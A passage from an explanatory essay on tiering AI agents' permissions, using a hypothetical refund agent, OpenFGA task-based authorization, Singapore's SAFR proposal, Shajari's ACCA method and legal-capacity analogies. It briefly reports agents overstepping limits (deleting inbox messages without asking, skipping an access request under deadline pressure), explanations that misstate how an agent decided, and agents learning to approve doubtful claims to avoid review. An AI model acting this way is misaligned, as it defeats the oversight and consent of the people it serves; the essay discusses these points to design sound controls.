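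Neither company asks applicants to prepare evidence of rollback or insurance. This makes sense for their purposes, because nobody can recall an exploit once a criminal has it. But a retailer shouldn't copy these lists for a refund agent, where the main danger is a mistake by an honest company.

### Standing permissions, single-use permissions and chains

Tomašev and colleagues propose granting permissions according to the stakes. For routine work that is easy to reverse, an agent gets standing permission based on attributes that others can verify, such as membership of an organisation, a current safety certificate and a reputation score above a set level. For high-stakes work, such as healthcare, the agent gets access only for the current task and only while that task lasts. A person or a third party may also have to approve the access.

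The stricter rule guards against what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program that holds valid credentials into misusing them. When the refund agent changes a supplier's bank details, the accounts system receives a valid login whether the request came from the supplier or a fraudster. Verifying the retailer doesn't help, because the retailer is who it claims to be. A single-use permission gives the fraudster less time, but someone still has to phone the supplier to confirm the change.

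A weakness of the proposal for low-stakes work is that an easily verified attribute can have little relevance. An agent's membership of an organisation proves whose agent it is, but not whether that organisation can undo a mistake. A certificate recording a recent rollback drill would be more useful to the retailer's bank than a general reputation score.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. Suppose the refund agent asks a courier's agent whether a parcel came back. Under what Tomašev and colleagues call privilege attenuation, the refund agent may pass on only the access needed for that job, such as permission to read one return record, rather than its access to all the retailer's orders. They would also limit which permissions an agent may pass on at all. An agent can be good at refunds but bad at judging whether another agent is trustworthy, so an outside verifier might have to approve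 the transfer.

The cyber programmes restrict companies in a similar way. OpenAI bars customers from extending Daybreak to their own customers, and runs a separate partner programme for firms that want to build it into products. Anthropic requires an approved security firm to get further approval before serving clients. In Anthropic's managed-service option, the firm's staff review the work before the client receives it, and the client never prompts the model.

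Responsibility stays the same along the chain even as access shrinks. If the courier's agent wrongly reports a return and the retailer loses £100, the retailer claims from the courier, which can claim from any subcontractor it used. Tomašev and colleagues hold each party accountable for the whole task it accepted. Because a user can't reasonably audit every agent in a long chain, they suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either take full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person to renew its authority. An agent has no money of its own, so its taking responsibility means little unless a solvent or insured company backs it.

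### Actual and apparent authority

A customer who deals with the refund agent can't see these limits. The same problem has long existed in law with human agents, who act for someone else, called the principal. Actual authority is what the principal has allowed the agent to do. Apparent authority is what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do because of how the principal has presented the agent.

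The English Court of Appeal explained the difference between actual and apparent authority in *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964). A director had acted as managing director without being appointed to the post, and the board knew and let him continue. He hired a firm of architects, and the court made the company pay their fees. The appearance of authority had to come from the company, so an agent can't acquire apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

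Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy that sells help with such matters, argues that the same principle applies identically to AI agents. In its example, an agent called "VP of Procurement" has more apparent authority than one called "Junior Clerk", even if both work under the same technical limits. This is persuasive because the company chooses the title. But "identically" is too strong, because an agent in the legal sense has traditionally been a person, and a court might treat software as the company's own tool. Even then, the company could be bound by what the software said.

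Suppose the retailer's payment system blocks refunds above £100, but the agent signs its emails "Customer Resolutions Manager" and promises someone £400. The system would block the payment, but the customer may still be able to hold the retailer to the promise. The retailer could prevent this by scanning outgoing messages for amounts above the limit, or by saying in every message that staff must confirm larger refunds.

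Thoughtworks recommends disclaimers of this kind, along with a named executive who answers for each agent. It cites an experiment from April 2026, in which Andon Labs gave an agent $100,000 and the lease on a San Francisco shop and told it to make a profit. The agent tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan because of a badly completed form, and it failed to schedule staff for opening day. According to Thoughtworks, nobody had been designated as the agent's principal. If a deployer can't name the person responsible for an agent, that is a good reason to keep the agent at a low tier.

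### The refund agent at two retailers

In a hypothetical case, a vendor supplies the same refund agent to a national chain and a small shop, and sets the highest tier that each can switch on. The chain issues 2,000 refunds a day and the shop issues 200. Both hold each refund for a day before paying it, so staff can cancel mistakes.

Every three months the shop plants some wrong refunds to see whether staff catch them. In the last drill, staff cancelled 90% of them before any money left. The chain has a written procedure, a security certificate and large cash reserves, but nobody there has tried the procedure.

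One weekend the agent misreads the returns policy, and half of its refunds are wrong. The shop faces 200 wrong refunds, worth £20,000, but loses only £2,000 if its staff do as well as they did in the drill. The chain is ten times larger, so it faces 2,000 wrong refunds, worth £200,000. It loses £20,000 if its procedure works as well as the shop's, but it has never tested that procedure and loses the full £200,000 if the procedure fails.

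The vendor could therefore let the shop's agent issue refunds alone under a daily cap, but require staff at the chain to approve each one. At £2 a check, approval would cost the chain £4,000 a day. If the checks caught 80% of the errors, the most the chain could lose that weekend would fall to £40,000. If a drill costs £900, the chain has an obvious reason to run one. Over three months, drills cost the shop 5p per refund and the chain half a penny, but even 5p is far less than the £2 cost of a check.

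The chain could fairly object that it can afford to lose £200,000 of its own money on refunds it wrongly pays. But customers bear the loss when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, and the chain hasn't shown that anyone would notice that loss.

The chain's money counts in its favour for changes to suppliers' bank details. Both retailers need a person to approve each change, but if £10,000 still goes to a thief, the chain can pay the supplier again that day and the shop may not be able to. The vendor could ask the shop for insurance or a £10,000 reserve before enabling the tool. A shop with a dozen suppliers might sensibly decline and have someone enter new details by hand.

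## Tying permissions to the setting and shrinking them when it changes

The small shop earned its agent's permissions when returns were ordinary, refunds ran at about 200 a day, and staff could cancel a mistake before any money left. The drill it passed is weak evidence of how it would cope with 2,000 refunds on the morning after a product recall.

An operating context records those conditions, and it is useful only if someone can tell when the agent has left it. Software can check a limit such as "no more than 40 refund requests an hour", but "normal trading" is too vague because staff could disagree about whether the week before Christmas counts. The table shows an example operating context for the shop's refunds, with invented limits.

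| Condition | Limit for refunds without approval | What the shop checks | Response outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Ordinary returns, no recalled products | Product number against the recall list | Staff take over the case |
| Data | The customer's own order and the courier's scan | Access log | Software blocks the request and alerts staff |
| People affected | Customers with personal accounts | Account type | Staff handle business customers, whose contracts may differ |
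| Jurisdiction | Orders delivered in the UK | Delivery address | Staff check the local rules on returns |
| Hours | 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., when someone can answer an alert | Clock and staff rota | The refund waits until morning |
| Volume | 40 requests an hour and £25,000 a day | Running totals | Staff approve each refund |
| Network | Courier's data less than an hour old | Time of the last update | Refunds wait for new data |
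| Market | Fewer than 5 empty boxes in the last 100 returns opened | Warehouse records | Staff approve each refund |

The limits should match what the shop has tested. Its drill covered about £20,000 of refunds a day, so a limit of £50,000 would be a guess. Drone operators do something similar in official risk assessments, when they describe where and how they will fly.

The shop shouldn't rely on the agent to report whether it is within its limits. If the agent chose the complaint category, it would be deciding whether its own limits applied, and it could miss a recalled kettle that a customer described as an unwanted gift. The shop can avoid this by comparing the product number with the recall list.

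It is safer to treat a condition as breached when it can't be checked. If the courier's feed goes down, for example, the shop can't tell which parcels have come back, and an agent that carried on might refund parcels that were never returned.

The right response also depends on what the agent has already done. A refund request at 3 a.m. can wait until morning, but if the agent has already promised the customer the money, whoever takes over needs to know.

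### From a written permission to an enforced limit

OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* shows how software can enforce limits like these. OpenFGA is an open-source system for managing permissions, and in this guide an agent starts with none. It receives only what its current task requires. For a refund, the process could work like this:

1. A customer complains about order 4417. The shop's software opens a task and records that the task may read that order and refund it.
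2. The software links the task to the refund agent. If a different agent tries to use the task, the check in step 4 fails.
3. The software attaches limits to each permission. The guide's examples are a permission that expires after 10 minutes and one that allows only two calls.
4. Before each call, a gateway in front of the payment system queries OpenFGA, which returns "allowed" or "not allowed".
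5. If the call is allowed, the gateway makes the payment with a credential that the agent never holds. It logs the request, the decision and the result.
6. When the task ends, the software deletes its permissions.

The shop is responsible for the gateway and the log in step 5. OpenFGA only returns a decision, so it doesn't protect the payment system if the agent has its own login there.

Permissions can be broad or narrow. In the guide's example, one task can send any message on Slack, a workplace chat service, while another can write to only one channel. A user can also allow a tool for a whole session, or choose "always allow", which lasts across sessions. "Always allow" interrupts the user least, but it is the most likely to remain in force after conditions have changed.

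The guide has no example of a spending cap, but a rule that compares the day's refunds with a cap would work much like its limit on calls. In both cases, the shop's own software has to supply the running total. For refunds, the software also has to reserve the money as part of the check. Otherwise, if the agent has refunded £24,900 under a daily cap of £25,000 and two £100 refunds arrive at the same moment, the software could check both before it records either. Both would pass, and the total would reach £25,100.

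The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed a similar approach for the finance industry in a paper of 3 July 2026, written with financial institutions and technology firms. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), the framework, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), covers what an agent may do, how a firm assesses each proposed action before it happens, and what records the firm keeps to review and correct bad outcomes. It also covers when a person should step in, according to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*.

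That last point is important because MAS expects agents to act faster than people can practically oversee, according to Bernama's *Singapore Unveils Safeguards Framework For AI Agents In Finance*. Software therefore has to check routine actions and pass selected ones to a person. For the refund agent, a useful record would include the order, the scan, the limits in force at the time and the result, so staff could later work out whether the agent or its limits were at fault. SAFR is a proposal, and Baker McKenzie notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

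### Learning permissions from users' choices

Somebody still has to decide which permissions a task needs, and OpenFGA describes this as an active area of research. One option is to predict what the user would allow.

For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person trained an imaginary personal assistant by answering 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as calendars and banking apps. They could choose to always share, share this time, refuse this time or never share. In five questions, the assistant also requested data that the tool didn't need. Every question carried a warning that this might happen.

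Participants chose "always share" in 55.6% of decisions about entertainment and 22.2% of those about finance. Some press coverage misreported these figures as shares of people. Choices varied even within travel, where participants chose "always share" in 43.9% of decisions about calendars but only 17.8% of those about cloud storage, from which the assistant would fetch documents such as passport scans. A single permission for all of travel would not reflect this difference.

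All but 3% of participants shared some data that a tool didn't need. They shared such data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they had correctly identified it as unnecessary. They also withheld data that tools did need, including US Social Security numbers in about 46% of cases.

Participants did react when the assistant asked for too much data. On the five questions with unneeded data, 79% chose "never share" at least once, compared with 68% on the other questions. The difference is more convincing because people had fewer chances to choose "never share" on those five.

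Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicts a user's choices from that person's earlier decisions and those of similar users. It was right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model answered only if it was highly confident, but it then covered only about a quarter of requests. With no history of the user's decisions, it was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always answering "share", which would have been right about 69% of the time on the same decisions.

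These figures measure how often the model agrees with users, not how safe its choices are. If a user would share unneeded data, the model is marked correct for sharing it too, so a model with a perfect score would over-share whenever its user would. The scenarios were also imaginary, and people may choose differently when their own bank account is involved.

Permissions should also account for the interests of people other than the user. A customer might want the refund agent to pay any card he names, but that would also let a thief using his account collect the refund. In Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*, Brian Sathianathan of the software company Iterate.ai argues that in regulated industries, legal requirements must override learned preferences. A sensible rule is to let users' preferences narrow an agent's permissions but never widen them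 beyond the deployer's limits.

### When the written limit isn't the real one

A policy can cap refunds at £100 while the agent's login to the payment system lets it refund any amount. OpenFGA reports that credentials usually give agents broad access because the underlying systems don't support finer permissions. Even a careful company can therefore have an agent with more access than its policy allows, without knowing it.

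The safety researcher who lost messages from her inbox had the same gap in her setup. Her agent could delete messages, and nothing outside the agent enforced her instruction to ask first.

Gaps also open over time. Staff may forget to delete a permission after a task, or give the agent a second route to the same records through a shared administrator account. Credentials that are too narrow for an agent's permitted work can also leave it with too much access, because a busy employee may lend it an administrator's login for the afternoon and forget to take it back.

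The shop can test its limits by using the agent's credentials to try to break them in a test copy of its systems. It could try to refund £101, send a refund to a new card, issue a refund at 3 a.m. and view an order with no open complaint. If any of these attempts succeeds, the systems aren't enforcing that limit. The shop should repeat the test whenever it connects a new tool.

A credential can also be out of date by the time the agent uses it, even if it was correct when the software issued it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* cites a hypothetical case from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance. A purchasing agent gets approval to buy something, the user's spending limit then falls, and the agent completes the purchase with the old approval.

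### Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization

Mehdi Shajari, an independent researcher, wrote that paper. His method, ACCA, recalculates what an agent may do as conditions change. It depends on distinguishing evidence that is valid from evidence that applies.

Suppose a company tests a trading agent in calm markets, and the agent does well. Then prices start to swing more sharply than they did in the test. The results are still valid, in that nobody has tampered with them, but they no longer apply, even if the agent hasn't changed, because they don't show how it trades in a market this volatile.

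Shajari expresses the idea formally. In slightly simplified notation:

- E* = {e : e is valid and e applies to X}
- A = F(M, X, E*, C, P), where A ≤ M

The function F determines A, the authority the agent has now, from five inputs. X is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, and E* is the evidence that counts in that state. C is the set of claims that this evidence supports, such as "this agent can trade safely on its own". M is the maximum authority the agent's owner has set, and P is the policy that applies, including the owner's tolerance for risk. New evidence can raise A as far as M, but only the owner or someone else with that right can raise M.

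Each time A rises or falls, a version number increases by one. In Shajari's illustration, a trading system approves an order under version 41 and queues it. Before the order goes out, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and the version becomes 42. Software at the last step compares the two numbers and refuses the order. The agent needs a new approval under version 42 to try again.

Shajari tested the method on a prototype that trades through a simulated broker. At first the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000, under a maximum of $30,000. He then moved the simulated market into a state that the evidence didn't cover. The limit fell to $1,000, and the agent could only propose practice orders. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its authority under version 3.

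In a separate test, the system approved an order under version 1 and then moved to version 2. When the agent tried to use the old approval, a local gateway refused it before anything reached the simulated broker. As a control, Shajari changed a dashboard's colour theme, which left the agent's authority and existing approvals intact. The control matters because a system that reacted to every change would keep interrupting legitimate work.

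The resulting permissions also depend heavily on the owner. After the same market change and with the same evidence, a cautious policy cut the order limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while a more tolerant one set the limit at $5,000 and let live trading continue. ACCA can establish that the evidence no longer applies, but someone still has to decide how much risk to accept without it.

The evidence for ACCA comes only from simulated trading, and Shajari developed the method, the prototype and the tests together. He fed each change directly into the system, whereas a real monitor might detect a change late or miss it, and the old authority would remain in force until the change was detected. The prototype also relies on a prepared list of which evidence depends on which conditions, so it could not account for a dependency missing from the list.

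An order may also still go through if authority changes after the gateway's check but before an outside broker accepts the order. Payments have the same problem, because a company's decision to pay, the release of the instruction and the bank's acceptance are separate events. Once the bank has irrevocably accepted the payment, a new version number can't reverse it.

The version number also misses changes that affect only one action. In another of Shajari's examples, an agent with a $10,000 limit has approval for an $8,000 order, and the compliance team then withdraws that approval. The agent's general authority hasn't changed, so its version number stays the same. Shajari proposes a second version number for such cases, but the prototype doesn't use it to block orders. The shop would face the same problem if a supplier phoned to withdraw its confirmation of new bank details.

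### The refund agent during a fraud spike

Suppose fraudsters begin returning empty boxes to the small shop. The courier's scan still shows that a parcel came back, but it is no longer good evidence that the goods are inside. The agent is following its instructions as well as before, so reducing its permission is different from demoting it for poor performance.

On an ordinary day, 1% of the shop's 200 refunds are wrong, which costs £200. Having staff check them all would cost £400 and save £160, so the shop lets the agent pay refunds alone. During the spike, 10% are wrong, which costs £2,000 a day. Checking them all would still cost £400 but would save £1,600.

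This assumes that staff still catch 80% of the bad refunds. A clerk who approved refunds by looking at the courier's scan would catch none of the empty boxes. To catch them, staff need the warehouse's record of what was inside, which may take a day to arrive. The shop could also let the agent keep paying refunds alone, but only after the warehouse had recorded the contents. That would save staff time, though customers would still wait for the warehouse.

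At 2 p.m. on Tuesday, the warehouse finds its fifth empty box in 100 returns. The shop's software now requires approval for every refund and updates the agent's permissions from version 7 to version 8. The shop holds refunds for a day, so 150 that the agent approved under version 7 are still waiting. The payment gateway blocks them until staff have checked them.

If 15 of the 150 are fraudulent, the checks cost £300 and stop 12 of the 15, saving £1,200. Without the version check, the shop would pay all 15 and lose £1,500. The one-day hold matters as much as the version number because it gives the warehouse time to find the empty boxes before the shop pays.

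The agent can keep reading orders and drafting replies, since empty boxes don't make either more dangerous. A narrow restriction also limits the damage if someone triggers it deliberately. Shajari warns that an attacker could create alarming evidence just to make a system reduce an agent's authority. A competitor could do this to the shop by sending back a few empty boxes or flooding it with refund requests. If the shop responded by stopping all refunds, the competitor would have succeeded with little effort.

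Even during a real spike, 180 of the 200 refunds each day are legitimate, and those customers have to wait because of other people's fraud. The shop should set a maximum wait and bring in more staff if the queue approaches it. Once the number of empty boxes falls back below the limit, the agent can resume refunds under version 9. Approvals from version 7 stay invalid, so a fraudulent refund that was waiting on Tuesday can't go through when the restriction ends.

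## Choosing what the threshold measures: lessons from legal capacity

The shop's agent lost permissions during the fraud spike even though it was working as well as ever. It had originally gained them by meeting a threshold, and the shop had to choose what that threshold measured. The shop could have used the vendor's reputation, the agent's results from the previous month or its score on difficult test cases. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

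Lawyers have long argued about a similar choice for people. Legal capacity includes the power to make decisions that the law recognises, such as selling a house or agreeing to an operation. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in *General comment No. 1* (2014), describes three grounds on which countries take that power away:

- **Status:** the person belongs to a category, such as people with a particular diagnosis.
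- **Outcome:** other people expect the person's decision to have bad consequences.
- **Function:** an assessor finds that the person lacks the skills to make the decision.

The retailer would be using a status test if it let any agent built on a leading vendor's newest model issue refunds. This test is easy to apply because the model's name is in the contract. But the name doesn't show how the retailer wrote its returns policy into the agent's instructions, or whether the agent can read the courier's scan.

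With an outcome test, a manager might withdraw the permission after one bad refund, even if the agent decided correctly on the information it had. For example, the scan might have shown a return, but the box turned out to be empty. An agent that never looks at the scan will also seem competent on a day when every parcel comes back. A single result can be luck, though a long record of results is useful evidence.

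In a functional test, the shop would give the agent refund requests with known answers, including some where the customer's story conflicts with the scan, and count its mistakes. This takes more work, but it measures the ability the shop needs.

### Four abilities in the Mental Capacity Act

Under the functional test in the UK's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, people are unable to make a decision if they can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate the decision. The test applies to a particular matter at a particular time, so someone may be able to decide what to have for lunch but not whether to sell a house, or may be unable to decide about the house today but able to next week. The retailer could adapt each part of the test.

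| Ability in the Act | Possible test for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the information | Describe one return in formal English, in slang and with spelling mistakes. The decision should stay the same. |
| Retain it | Give the order date in the first message and ask for the refund in the thirtieth. The agent should still apply the deadline. |
| Use or weigh it | Change only the scan, from "returned" to "not returned". The decision should change. Then change only the customer's name. It should not. |
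| Communicate the decision | Have the agent record the order, the decision and the facts it relied on, so that staff can check them. |

Using or weighing information is probably the most important of these for an agent. An agent may recite the returns policy and then ignore it. If the shop asks why it paid a refund, its explanation may not match how it reached the decision. Changing one fact at a time is more reliable because it shows the shop which facts affect the result.

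Under the Act, relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding. A test for the refund agent should therefore include cases where waiting does harm, such as when a customer can't afford a replacement cooker until the refund arrives.

The Act also bars assessors from finding that someone lacks capacity merely because of their age or appearance, or because of a condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. A diagnosis of dementia can be a reason to assess someone, but it doesn't establish that they lack capacity. Similarly, a report that a model misreads dates is a reason to test the shop's agent on return deadlines. It doesn't prove that the agent gets them wrong, because the shop's software may calculate them.

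This rule protects people from being underestimated. Overestimating an agent is often more dangerous than underestimating it. A clerk who writes clear, courteous letters has usually read the file, but an agent can write an excellent letter about an order it has confused with another.

The Act combines a functional test with elements of status. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain causes their inability to decide. Someone who signs a lasting power of attorney, a document that lets another person decide on their behalf, must have capacity and be at least 18.

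### Fixed ages and individual judgement

The House of Lords' decision in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985) contains a classic English argument against relying on a fixed age. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters, challenged government guidance that let doctors, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without a parent's consent. The Court of Appeal agreed with her and set a limit of 16, partly to make the law certain. The Lords reversed the decision by three votes to two.

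Lord Fraser thought it close to absurd to suggest that a 15-year-old could not agree to have a broken arm set. Lord Scarman held that the parents' right to decide on treatment ends once a child has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the doctor proposes. For contraception, he thought a girl had to understand the moral and family questions, the emotional effects of pregnancy and its termination, and the health risks that contraception would not remove, as well as the medical advice. The same girl might therefore be able to consent to having a broken arm set but not to contraception.

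Understanding was also just one of five conditions that Lord Fraser set for doctors. The others were that the girl wouldn't involve her parents, that she was very likely to have sex anyway, that her health would probably suffer without advice or treatment, and that her best interests required it. Similarly, passing a functional test shows only that an agent can do the task. The retailer may still refuse permission because a rare mistake would cost too much.

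Lord Scarman accepted that individual assessment made the law less certain and gave doctors great responsibility. He trusted them with it because they had professional training, were bound by a strict ethical code and faced severe penalties for abuse. A company that tests its own agent may have none of these safeguards. If the manager who runs the test also earns a bonus for cutting staff costs, a fixed rule that she can't reinterpret may be safer than her judgement.

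Fixed lines can also vary by task. Lord Scarman cited the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who recorded that a boy could swear allegiance at 12, consent to marriage at 14 and be an executor at 18, and came of age at 21. A vendor could likewise require a newer model for refunds than for drafting replies.

Whether it is worth paying to test each shop individually depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose a vendor supplies 100 small shops, each of which pays 200 refunds a day. Its newest model works well in 90 of them, getting 1% of refunds wrong. In the other ten, it gets 10% wrong because the returns database is badly connected, which costs each shop an extra £1,800 a day. A rule based on the model's name would approve it in all ten. Testing every shop at £300 each would cost £30,000. If the tests found eight of the ten, they would save £14,400 a day and pay for themselves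 in just over two days. The model's name might be enough for drafting replies, where staff can correct a bad draft in a few minutes.

### What minors can buy

English contract law usually sorts minors' agreements by type, without assessing how well each minor understood the deal. Someone under 18 must pay a reasonable price for necessaries, which are goods that suit their way of life and actual needs. They must also honour a contract of employment or training that benefits them overall. An adult generally can't enforce other contracts against a minor, but the minor can enforce them against the adult.

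In *Nash v Inman* (1908), a tailor sued a Cambridge student, then a minor, over a bill for clothes that included eleven fancy waistcoats. The tailor lost because the student already had enough clothes. Under a similar rule in the Mental Capacity Act, adults who lack the capacity to make a contract must pay a reasonable price for goods and services that suit their condition in life and their requirements at the time.

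A retailer could apply the idea of actual needs by letting its agent reorder packing tape when stocks run low but not when the storeroom already holds a year's supply. A price cap alone would not prevent the unneeded orders, because each one is cheap.

Borrowing the rest of legal capacity law would be a mistake. The law protects minors by letting them escape bad bargains, and the adult on the other side bears the loss. If a retailer could escape its agent's promises in the same way, customers would bear the loss, even though the retailer chose the agent and customers can't see the agent's limits.

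### Reasoning and self-control

Even a good functional test can mislead if it is given only in calm conditions. *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. The researchers measured cognitive capacity with tests of memory and verbal fluency. They measured psychosocial maturity, roughly the ability to restrain oneself, through gambling choices, willingness to wait for a larger reward, resistance to friends' influence, and how long people paused before starting a puzzle.

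Cognitive capacity rose steeply until about age 16 and then changed little, but psychosocial maturity was still rising in the twenties across the whole sample. Age explained only about 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity, so many 17-year-olds must have had more self-restraint than some 25-year-olds.

The pattern did not hold in every country. Cognitive capacity followed an unusual course in Jordan, and psychosocial maturity had no significant age trend in Jordan or Kenya. Icenogle and colleagues compared people of different ages at one time, so they didn't track how individuals changed as they grew up. They also recruited in cities, through flyers, newspaper advertisements and word of mouth. Still, the gap appeared in enough countries to cast doubt on a single age of maturity.

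Icenogle and colleagues propose two legal ages. The lower age, perhaps 16, would apply where time pressure, strong emotion and coercion are unlikely to interfere with a decision. The higher age, 18 or older, would apply where they might.

This evidence is about people, and agents don't mature as people do. An agent's next version may be better at arithmetic but worse at resisting a persistent customer. But like people, agents can behave differently under pressure, as the test agent did when it skipped its access request after a tester mentioned a deadline.

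The shop could therefore test its agent with 100 refund requests that it ought to refuse, sending each one twice, first calmly and then with pressure. In the second version, the customer might have a plane to catch, forward a fake email from the manager or ask for the tenth time. Suppose the agent correctly refuses 98 of the calm requests and 80 of the others. The average of 89% would obscure this difference. The shop could let the agent handle calm requests on its own and send the others to staff. If the software recognises pressure reliably, a fraudster could avoid the staff only by making the request calmly.

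### Whether the standard should rise with risk

In *Gillick*, Lord Scarman required more of a girl who wanted contraception because she had more to understand. It is less obvious that a decision should require greater ability just because it could do more harm.

The bioethicist James Drane proposed a sliding scale in the 1980s. For a safe treatment that clearly helps, a patient need only be aware of the situation and agree. If the treatment is riskier or its benefit less certain, the patient must understand the options and choose between them. A patient who makes a very dangerous choice, such as refusing a simple, life-saving treatment, must appreciate what the choice means for him and give rational grounds for it.

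Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave a fuller defence in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They saw judging competence as balancing respect for people's choices against protecting them from harm. The more harm a choice would probably do to the patient, the more ability they would require. They accepted that a patient could be competent to agree to a treatment but not to refuse it.

Mark Wicclair objected to this asymmetry. A patient who understands a treatment well enough to accept it would seem to understand it well enough to refuse it. If doctors raise the standard only when a patient refuses, they can overrule people for disagreeing with them. Wicclair also pointed out that a dangerous decision may be easy to understand, so danger alone doesn't make a decision more demanding.

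Scholars still disagree about whether the standard for decision-making capacity should rise with risk. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, found 41 publications that took a side, of which 22 supported a risk-sensitive standard. Supporters relied mostly on the idea's intuitive appeal and practical merits, while opponents worried mainly about paternalism. *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* argues for such a standard by treating competence as a way to decide who has authority over a decision.

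Some psychiatrists already work with a sliding scale. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study, describes a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing who was at first found to lack the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. Someone else had made the first assessment, so the lower risk may not fully explain the change.

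In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, the philosopher Govert den Hartogh agrees with Wicclair that a patient can't be competent to choose one option but incompetent to choose the other, because the task is to decide between them. But he thinks the risks help to define that task, so a risky decision can still require more competence, whichever option the patient prefers.

### Paying a refund and refusing one

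The asymmetry that troubled Wicclair is much less of a problem for agents. A patient's right to accept treatment means little without a right to refuse it. But an agent's permission only determines which of its decisions take effect without review, so the retailer can set different rules for "yes" and "no".

Suppose a shop's agent pays 200 refunds a day and refuses 20 requests, four of them wrongly. Each wrong refusal costs a customer about £100. Having staff check the refusals costs £40 a day and, if they catch 80% of the errors, saves customers £320. The shop can therefore let the agent pay refunds without review but have staff check its refusals. It can justify this without claiming that the agent understands refund requests only when it approves them.

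Reviewing refusals doesn't catch wrong payments, so the shop still needs to check a sample of payments. If the vendor later trains the agent to need fewer reviews, the agent may learn to pay doubtful claims, because paying avoids a review.

It also needs a safe way to wait. A bank's agent that sees a suspicious payment can block the card, which may strand a traveller, or leave it active, which may let a thief keep spending. If nobody can review the case in time, the agent has to be good at judging both when to act and when not to, as den Hartogh's argument suggests.

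Wicclair's distinction between danger and difficulty is still useful. Changing a supplier's bank details is dangerous but simple, because the main rule is to wait until someone has phoned the supplier. A reply to a grieving customer is hard to write but unlikely to cost much money. For the bank-details agent, a retailer should allow fewer failures to follow the simple rule rather than set a harder reasoning test. It should separately require stronger evidence that the failure rate is that low, and how much evidence is enough is a statistical question.

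The standard can also fall while the agent stays the same. If the retailer's bank starts holding the first payment to every changed account, a wrong change becomes less dangerous, and the retailer might accept an error rate it would have rejected before. Similarly, a decision about food can become less demanding when the risk of choking is lower.

### The UN Committee's objection to functional tests

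The UN Committee argues that assessors apply functional tests of mental capacity to disabled people in a discriminatory way. It also argues that using the tests means presuming to measure accurately what goes on inside a person's mind, and then taking away a basic right from anyone who fails. The Committee wants countries to recognise everyone's legal capacity, regardless of their decision-making skills, and to offer support to those who want it.

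The Mental Capacity Act is open to the first objection because it applies only to people with an impairment of the mind or brain. If two people are equally unable to weigh a decision, the Act can apply to one but not the other. Dropping the impairment requirement and giving everybody the same functional test would make the law more equal, but it would not answer the Committee's second objection.

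Freeman, Kolappa and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights*, argue that the Committee's position could undermine other rights of people with mental illness, including their rights to health and life. If doctors may never treat someone without consent, a person in a severe crisis may go without treatment they would have wanted when well. The Committee says that where nobody can establish what a person wants, even after significant effort, others should follow the best interpretation of their will and preferences. But somebody still has to decide that the person's wishes can't be established, and that judgement looks rather like an assessment of capacity.

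Refund software loses no legal right when it fails a test, so the objection about rights doesn't apply to it. The doubt about reading minds still applies, and it gives the retailer another reason to test what the agent does instead of relying on its explanations, and to draw conclusions only about cases like those in the test.

### Testing the agent with its tools

The UN Committee and the UK Parliament agree that people should get help with decisions. Under the Act, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help have failed. A person who understands an explanation only in simple language or with pictures still counts as understanding it. The Committee's examples of help include trusted friends, sign-language interpreters and statements of a person's wishes made in advance.

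An agent can have support too, and it makes sense to test the agent with that support. Suppose the refund agent works out return deadlines correctly in 90 of 100 cases on its own and in 99 with a date calculator. If it will have the calculator at work, 99 is the more relevant score. The permission then applies to the agent and calculator together, just as Hsu and colleagues attach their claims to a whole deployment, and it should end if the calculator stops working. The shop should still test the agent with and without the calculator to see how much its accuracy depends on the tool.

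A test can also give the agent too much help. If staff correct the agent's hardest cases during the trial, the score partly measures their work. Keeping the permission after removing those staff would be misleading.

Support has a different purpose for people. The Committee insists that it must follow a person's own will and preferences, so a helper who overrules the person is no longer giving support. For an agent, the most valuable checks are often those that can overrule it. When the payment system blocks a £400 refund, it protects the retailer, regardless of the agent's goal.

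### Why agents start without a presumption of capacity

Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person is assumed to have capacity, and anyone who claims otherwise must show that the person more likely than not lacks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes wrong findings in either direction as serious moral failures. Assessors who wrongly find that someone has capacity fail to protect a person who can't decide alone, while those who wrongly find that someone lacks it take away that person's power to direct their own life.

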